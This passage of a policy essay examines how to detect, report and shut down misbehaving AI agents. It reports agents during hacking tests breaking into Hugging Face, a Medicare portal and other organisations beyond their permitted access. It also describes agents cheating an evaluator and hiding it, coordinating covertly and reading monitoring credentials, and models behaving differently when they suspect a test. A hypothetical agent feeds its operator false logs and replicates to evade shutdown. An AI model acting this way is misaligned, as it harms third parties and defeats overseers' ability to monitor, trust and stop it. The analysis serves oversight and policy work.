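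The slowest part is compensation for further damage, such as lost work or illness. A foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the target, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At the current rate, it would settle about 4,600 by the end of 2027, less than half the number required. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government expects to miss the target and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

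Much of this delay comes from trying to calculate each person's loss exactly. A flat payment is quicker but gives some people too much and others too little. The Dutch government promised every recognised parent at least €30,000, and for about 60 per cent of them the full assessment did not raise that amount. Australia lets most claimants choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment that could bring much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments. Offering the choice seems sensible, although people who need money urgently may accept the small sum even if they have a strong claim to a larger one.

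### What money cannot restore

Beach wrote of Robodebt's victims that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". Many documented deaths were connected with a Robodebt, and mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. The new settlement lets close relatives claim up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness caused by a death to which the debt materially contributed.

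Other losses are irreversible because the correction came too late. A family that lost its home in 2014 cannot get back the years its children would have spent at the local school. Some marriages ended under the pressure of debt. Dutch authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though a later study by the national statistics office found no sign that the scandal had made this more likely on average. Michigan could withdraw a finding of fraud but could not reverse the job rejections that followed it. Even in England, some students who got their grades back found their chosen course full and had to wait a year.

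With decisions of this kind, the chance to prevent harm is gone long before the agency finishes its paperwork, so delaying the harmful step would help. If an agency could not collect a disputed debt until an independent body had confirmed it, most of the mistakes would still cause worry and wasted time, but far fewer would lead to someone losing their home.

### Rolling back an AI agent

Engineers can fix some faults more quickly by rolling the system back to a copy saved before the fault began. This works only if such a copy exists and somebody knows it is clean. For the ministry agent that maintains supplier records, the sampling described earlier gives officials about an 87 per cent chance of noticing a recurring fault within ten working days. If the ministry kept old versions for only ten working days, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of discovering the fault after the last clean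 copy had gone. Keeping them for twenty working days would reduce this to about 2 per cent.

A clean copy also lacks every change made after it was saved. If staff make 150 correct edits a day to the same database, restoring a copy from ten working days earlier would erase 1,500 of them. The ministry can avoid this if its log shows who made each change, what information they used, and which later changes depended on it. Officials can then undo the agent's edits and leave the others in place. The Dutch benefits office needed the same records and could not easily produce them.

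Restoring a database also does not reverse what has happened outside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Restoring the stock list from before the giveaway would have made the list wrong, because the console would still be gone. The operator would have to ask for the console back and cancel the fish order. Such remedies depend on other people's cooperation, and there may be no remedy for a leaked medical record.

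The agent also needs a safe state to return to. If its notes contain a false conclusion or an instruction planted by an outsider, it would repeat the damage in the restored database, so officials would have to reset its notes and replace its passwords. If the fault lies in the underlying model, last month's version may have the same flaw but not have shown it yet. The only safe state may then be one in which staff do the work without the agent. England could fall back on its teachers' judgement because schools had submitted it before the algorithm ran, but a ministry that has dismissed its records staff has no such fallback.

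Regulators are in a weaker position than the ministry, since the company that runs an agent usually holds the logs and saved copies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which does not equip regulators to intervene in agents' actions. A regulator could require companies to keep clean copies for a minimum period and to practise restoring them, as many already do with ordinary backups. The copies and logs should be in an account the agent cannot access, because officials cannot rely on a record the agent could have changed.

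## Noticing that an AI agent is out of its operator's control

An operator can restore a clean copy only after learning that something has gone wrong. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders uninvolved in the tests. The two companies have published enough dates to show how long they took to notice.

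### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers to look for answers to a test of hacking ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

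- **12 May.** During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service. It is supposed to work alone.
- **26 May.** An agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this activity in late May.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the service as a message board, and let the test continue.
- **4 to 8 July.** The agents' activity crashes the service. Security staff open an incident and rebuild it. Testing resumes, and by 8 July the agents have a new message board and internet access again.
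- **9 to 13 July.** Agents break into an application on the cloud platform Modal and then into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announces it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19 to 21 July.** Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It connects the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and says so publicly the next day.

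Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. The alert resembles the 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's staff ignored, except that OpenAI's staff investigated. They knew what the agents were doing and judged that it could go on, so their mistake was more a bad decision than a failure to detect. In early July, however, the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the contact between agents meant, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May.

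The repair therefore fixed the damaged service but left the agents' behaviour as it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", although important warnings are easy to spot afterwards and a company that trains agents on this scale must see a lot of odd traffic that turns out to be harmless.

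The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it. Monitoring systems therefore need the same protection from the agent as backups and logs do.

### The Medicare portal

In a separate case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

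The breach took place early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent several days confirming the weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail.

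The government said no personal information was exposed, and the deputy prime minister called the files "not particularly sensitive". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese nevertheless complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to give notice and had done so in an unacceptable way. That report dates the breach to 18 July, but Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and the tabled documents both date it to June.

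Australia's own agencies had also missed a break-in. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July, nobody in the government knew that an agent from the same company had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Because of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began on 23 July to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models broke into the systems of three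 real organisations. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside computers before the package registry's automatic security removed it after about an hour.

The first search relied on AI to decide where to look, and it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although a different search might find incidents that Claude missed.

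Anthropic took only two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. The delay occurred because it had not searched records it already had. By the time of the first announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it mentioned, and neither had noticed anything.

### How the delays compare with the time available

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's four incidents |
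|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 26 May (internet access), 11 July (Hugging Face's servers) | 19 June | January (the fourth), April onwards (the first three) |
| Noticed first by | OpenAI staff in late May; Hugging Face in July | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Meaning understood | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July (the first three), August (the fourth) |
| Delay until then | 55 days from internet access | Up to 54 days | Three to four months for the earliest of the first three, at least six for the fourth |
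| Authority told | OpenAI's first statement mentions no report | 10 September, 83 days after the breach | Anthropic's first statement mentions no report |

For Hugging Face, the intervention window can run 46 days, from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May to 11 July, when agents entered the company's servers. OpenAI took 55 days just to understand the problem, nine days longer than the window, even before allowing any time to decide on a response. If staff had stopped the agents on 27 June, they would have done so after 32 days, two weeks before the breach. People could have acted fast enough to prevent this breach, unlike the trading losses in the earlier example.

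The window was much shorter once testing resumed on 8 July. The agents entered Hugging Face three days later, and a company that reviews its tests weekly could easily have missed the whole attack. The window for the Medicare portal was about an hour, between four and five in the morning, so no reporting procedure could have prevented that breach. OpenAI would have needed a limit that blocked the agent automatically, or a monitor with the power to stop it.

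The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring might have been enough to catch them, but random checks would not have been. The first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006. If staff had read a random 1 per cent of the runs, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of picking at least one of the six. Random checks work for an error that recurs every day, as in the example of the ministry's supplier records, but these harmful runs were too rare.

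Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an agent while it works caught them reliably. Those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the case of the malicious package. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

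### The UN panel's warning

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Its definition of loss of control is close to the one given earlier, but also covers autonomous systems that people can no longer reliably direct. The panel says that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents.

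In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that neglect of basic security practices is the default explanation. It is more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that understand them and plan around them. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

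The conclusion is modest but seems right. Hugging Face stopped agents that sent each other conflicting instructions, got in each other's way and left a long written trail. More capable agents might make fewer of these mistakes. They might also be better behaved, but the evidence for this is uncertain. In July Anthropic thought its incidents gave some grounds for this view, because its newest model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, while an older one had carried on. But when Anthropic later reran that episode from different points in the transcript, the newest model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

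### Models that suspect a test

Developers and governments hope to find dangerous behaviour before a model is released. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misbehaviour this serious, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

Better exercises may not be enough, because models increasingly consider whether they are in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

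Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If every run is a fair guide to ordinary use, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misconduct is below 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 per cent. If the model writes in 960 of the runs that it may be in a test, and the regulator discards those, 40 remain and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7 per cent. Discarding all 960 runs is pessimistic, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. But the remaining 40 are not fully reliable either, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

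Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, the models seem to have attacked their targets more readily because they believed or pretended that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case, the two newer models it tried took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the surroundings really were simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

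AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of its own hacking tests, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of them. Its follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. These models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The same uncertainty applies to tests of whether models accept being shut down, which a later section discusses.

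Tests can still show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it will not do it. A government that wants to know how agents behave in ordinary use therefore also needs records of that use, and reports from the companies that hold them.

### Who has to report an incident

Two members of the US House responded to OpenAI's announcement within days by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act (Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But officials can hardly order a shutdown if nobody tells them about the problem. California and the EU already require some reports, and New York soon will.

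| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | A list close to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
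| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable emergency authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

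SB 53 would probably not have covered most of the incidents. Nobody died or was injured, and the law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The incidents could therefore qualify only as deception. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face case might qualify, because the UN panel found that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the episode did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents look further from the definition. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

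California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a company filed one. New York's act was not in force during any of the incidents. Its definition is similar, so the results would probably have been the same, but with a shorter deadline.

Commentators differ on whether the EU's AI Act requires companies to report such incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. These views are compatible because the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released and took part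 in the breach. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. The exemption may also cover the Medicare agent and Anthropic's pre-release tests, and the Medicare breach probably did not cause harm serious enough to be reportable.

Even a law that covered every incident would not shorten the longest delays, because deadlines generally start when the developer discovers the incident. If all three sets of rules had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU's code and 27 August in California. Each date is at least two weeks before the company wrote to Australia, but the rules would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. The reports would have gone to authorities in New York, the EU and California, and none of the rules would have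 required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

A duty to report warnings as well as harm would do more. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the unauthorised internet access its staff saw in late May, a regulator could have asked questions in June, and other developers might have searched their own records sooner. The reporting threshold would have to be set carefully, because Anthropic's initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which only a handful contained a serious incident. A workable rule might cover only confirmed cases in which an agent gets past a limit on its access, whether or not it harms anyone. It might also require the developer to notify the owner of any system the agent enters. Australia's government could include both duties, and an inbox that someone monitors at night, in the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

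## Ordering an AI system shut down and carrying out the order

An early warning is useful only if someone has the legal power to stop the system and someone, perhaps a different person, is able to stop it. Most current proposals focus on the legal power, although the US government has already used a law written for another purpose to force a company to withdraw two frontier models.

### The order of June 2026

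At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to ensure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that no customer had access.

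The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department may send one if it finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

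The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its built-in safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had described only one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could do the same. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

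Late in June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It revoked the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

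The conditions for this shutdown were nearly ideal. Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order, and no system resisted, so the shutdown took about a day at most. Still, its effect was broader than the order. The government had restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 3 August five senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

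### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would create such a statute. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. To be covered, a system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

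Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
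- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights.

An order would then go through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
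2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies, saves the model's weights and records, tells users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. The department checks this by audit or inspection and sends Congress a report.
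5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, which does not pause the order. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request has failed. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines, and other violations up to $2 million. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $40 billion a year (an invented figure) takes in about $110 million a day, so the same fine would take less than a fifth of its revenue. The threat of a court injunction, which the Attorney General could request, would probably matter more to a company that size.

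*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a press report on the website of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, links the bill to the Hugging Face breach. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly connected its agents to the breach, and the bill does not fit the case well.

The main difficulty is that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Homeland Security could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the episode was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

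The other difficulty is that most of the activity came from an internal research model, which had no customers or revenue. The department might argue that the bill covers OpenAI's internal models because its commercial models make it a covered company, but the wording leaves this in doubt. The bill as drafted therefore seems not to cover the breach. Congress could remove much of the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

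Even with that change, an order might have come too late. The bill's 15-day deadline, like the other reporting deadlines, would have started only once OpenAI recognised the incident. Its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI itself had begun stopping the tests.

PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

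### Proposals and powers elsewhere

California is considering a power that could cover testing as well as commercial use. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a study of new safety rules. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

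*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Developers would need a verified procedure for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Verifying the procedure beforehand is useful because a company might otherwise discover during an emergency that its switch does not work. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign such a law.

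Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 suits a slow dispute better than an emergency. The European Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make the provider's promises in that dialogue binding. In its guidance, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it uses its formal powers when those dialogues are not enough. An association of small technology companies complained that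 Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop its developer from running it in California.

The British government refused to create a shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed one as an amendment to a cyber security bill and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes an amendment in the House of Commons that would have allowed ministers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency".

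Hale (2026) reports the refusal in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, whose title repeats the argument that a British switch would not protect against superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is true of a system running entirely on American servers, but it is a poor reason to have no power over data centres in Britain, where an ordinary malfunctioning agent might be running.

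| | Who could order a stop | What the order could cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control law | Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | In force; used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Large commercial systems, after an incident outside testing | In committee |
| California's report | The state government | Dangerous models, in an emergency | Recommendation |
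| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| British amendments | A government minister | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Refused by the government |

### Six ways to stop a system

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so pulling a single plug would not shut them down. It contrasts this with President Trump's remark about AI that "We'll have a little gear. Boom."

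*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American officials could do instead. The paper, by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan and three co-authors, arranges the options in six levels, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
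| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has itself been compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
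| 6. Cut grid power | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Officials would need the options lower in this table only if those above them had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer might be unwilling to act, perhaps for commercial reasons, or it might be unable to. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could try to cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to assume they are independent and unlikely to coincide.

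Axios reports that OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face breach by working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An AI monitor would watch the written reasoning of other AI systems. An automatic stop would save the time people spend reaching agreement, much as automatic limits do on stock exchanges. But it would need a more accurate trigger than Anthropic's initial scan of its old transcripts. If each flag in that scan had stopped an agent, about one run in fifty would have ended early, and almost none of those runs involved a serious incident.

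### An agent whose developer cannot stop it

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a moderately capable agent because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. In their scenario, a developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

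Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs.

The first three rungs have failed. The firm sees nothing wrong in its logs, nobody can revoke credentials they do not know about, and the developer cannot switch off the modified agent. The firm could still end the rental or ask the data centre to turn off the machines, but somebody would first have to persuade it that its own monitoring is wrong.

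The data centre could also act without the firm, but it would have to cut off a paying customer that insists everything is normal, on the word of, say, a hospital's security team. A cautious operator would probably ask for a court order, and Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily. But a judge would need evidence linking the attacks to those machines, and the agent would keep working while investigators collected it.

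If the operator refused, officials could ask network companies to cut the site off, but the agent would stay online if even one connection kept working. Suppose the site has twelve connections, each belonging to a different company, and each company has a 95 per cent chance of disconnecting in time (invented figures). If the companies act independently, the chance that all twelve succeed is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, so nearly half of such attempts would fail.

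The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much here. Homeland Security could order the developer to shut the agent down, but the developer cannot stop it. The firm that runs the agent probably earns much less than $500 million from it, and the data centre does not offer the model to anyone, so the Act's definitions may not cover either of them. The department could widen the definitions by rule, but it would have to do so before the emergency. The British amendments would have been more useful, because ministers could have given the order directly to the data centre.

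### Why cutting the power may not work

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia. The data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection, and they call cutting grid power at best a weak backstop.

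Officials would therefore have to stop the generators too, which would require the operator's cooperation or access to the building. But an operator willing to stop the generators would be willing to switch off the servers, and police who can enter the building can turn off the right machines without affecting the other customers. Cutting grid power seems useful mainly at small sites without generators, or to put pressure on an operator whose fuel will eventually run out.

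Such small sites may matter a lot, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. If a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips and each copy needs 16 to run (invented figures), the training site could run more than 3,000 copies, but one copy would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to train it. A government could list the few places where developers train frontier models and still not know where the copies it wants to shut down are running.

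An agent that can copy itself may spread faster than officials can shut it down. Suppose officials need three days to find and close a site, and the agent needs eight hours to set up a new copy elsewhere (also invented figures). By the time officials closed the original site, the agent could have made nine more copies, even if it made only one at a time. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down an agent probably won't work if it can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. Their analysis applies only to slower agents and to sites under American authority, but an agent might rent computers abroad.

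RAND, an American research institute, has studied more drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a rogue system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper examines three measures that one country might in principle carry out quickly by itself:

- Setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below.
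- Shutting down the global internet.
- Releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy data centres would also damage hospitals and the power grid. An internet shutdown would cut off much of the communication governments need to coordinate their response, and might leave copies of the system running on machines that can work offline. A specialised AI tool could be more selective, but its operators would have to keep control of that tool too. These measures are severe, which is a strong reason to act while the system is still on a few known machines.

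### Choosing the narrowest stop that works

Officials usually have options between doing nothing and cutting the power to a whole building. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out in *AI Kill Switches* that every part of an AI system's infrastructure offers both precise and blunt interventions. For example, a network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect a single chip or the entire site.

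The person who can carry out the intervention may not be the AI system's developer or owner. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore suggest that officials ask where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The table applies these questions to four incidents.

| Incident | Narrowest stop likely to work | Who can carry it out | Who else loses service |
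|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal misuses a commercial model | Block the account or internet address | The developer | Almost nobody |
| The ministry's agent makes wrong edits to supplier records | Revoke its database login | The ministry | Staff who rely on the agent |
| A commercial model has the same dangerous fault for every user | Disable the faulty capability or restore an earlier version | The developer | Users of that capability or version |
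| An agent has escaped and its operator does not know where it is | Several broad measures at once | Cloud companies, network companies and data centres | Other customers at the same sites |

The government issued the June order because it was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Going by Anthropic's account of the evidence, the company might have been able to block that method or limit the model's work on computer code. As far as the public record shows, the government went straight to a much broader measure, though it may have had evidence it did not share.

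Narrow measures are also easier to justify when the evidence is weak. Suppose a dangerous incident would cause $10 billion in damage. A full shutdown would prevent all of it but cost users $200 million, and slowing the model down would prevent 70 per cent of it and cost $20 million. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the net benefits in billions of dollars are:

- Full shutdown: 10*p* − 0.2
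- Slowing the model down: 7*p* − 0.02

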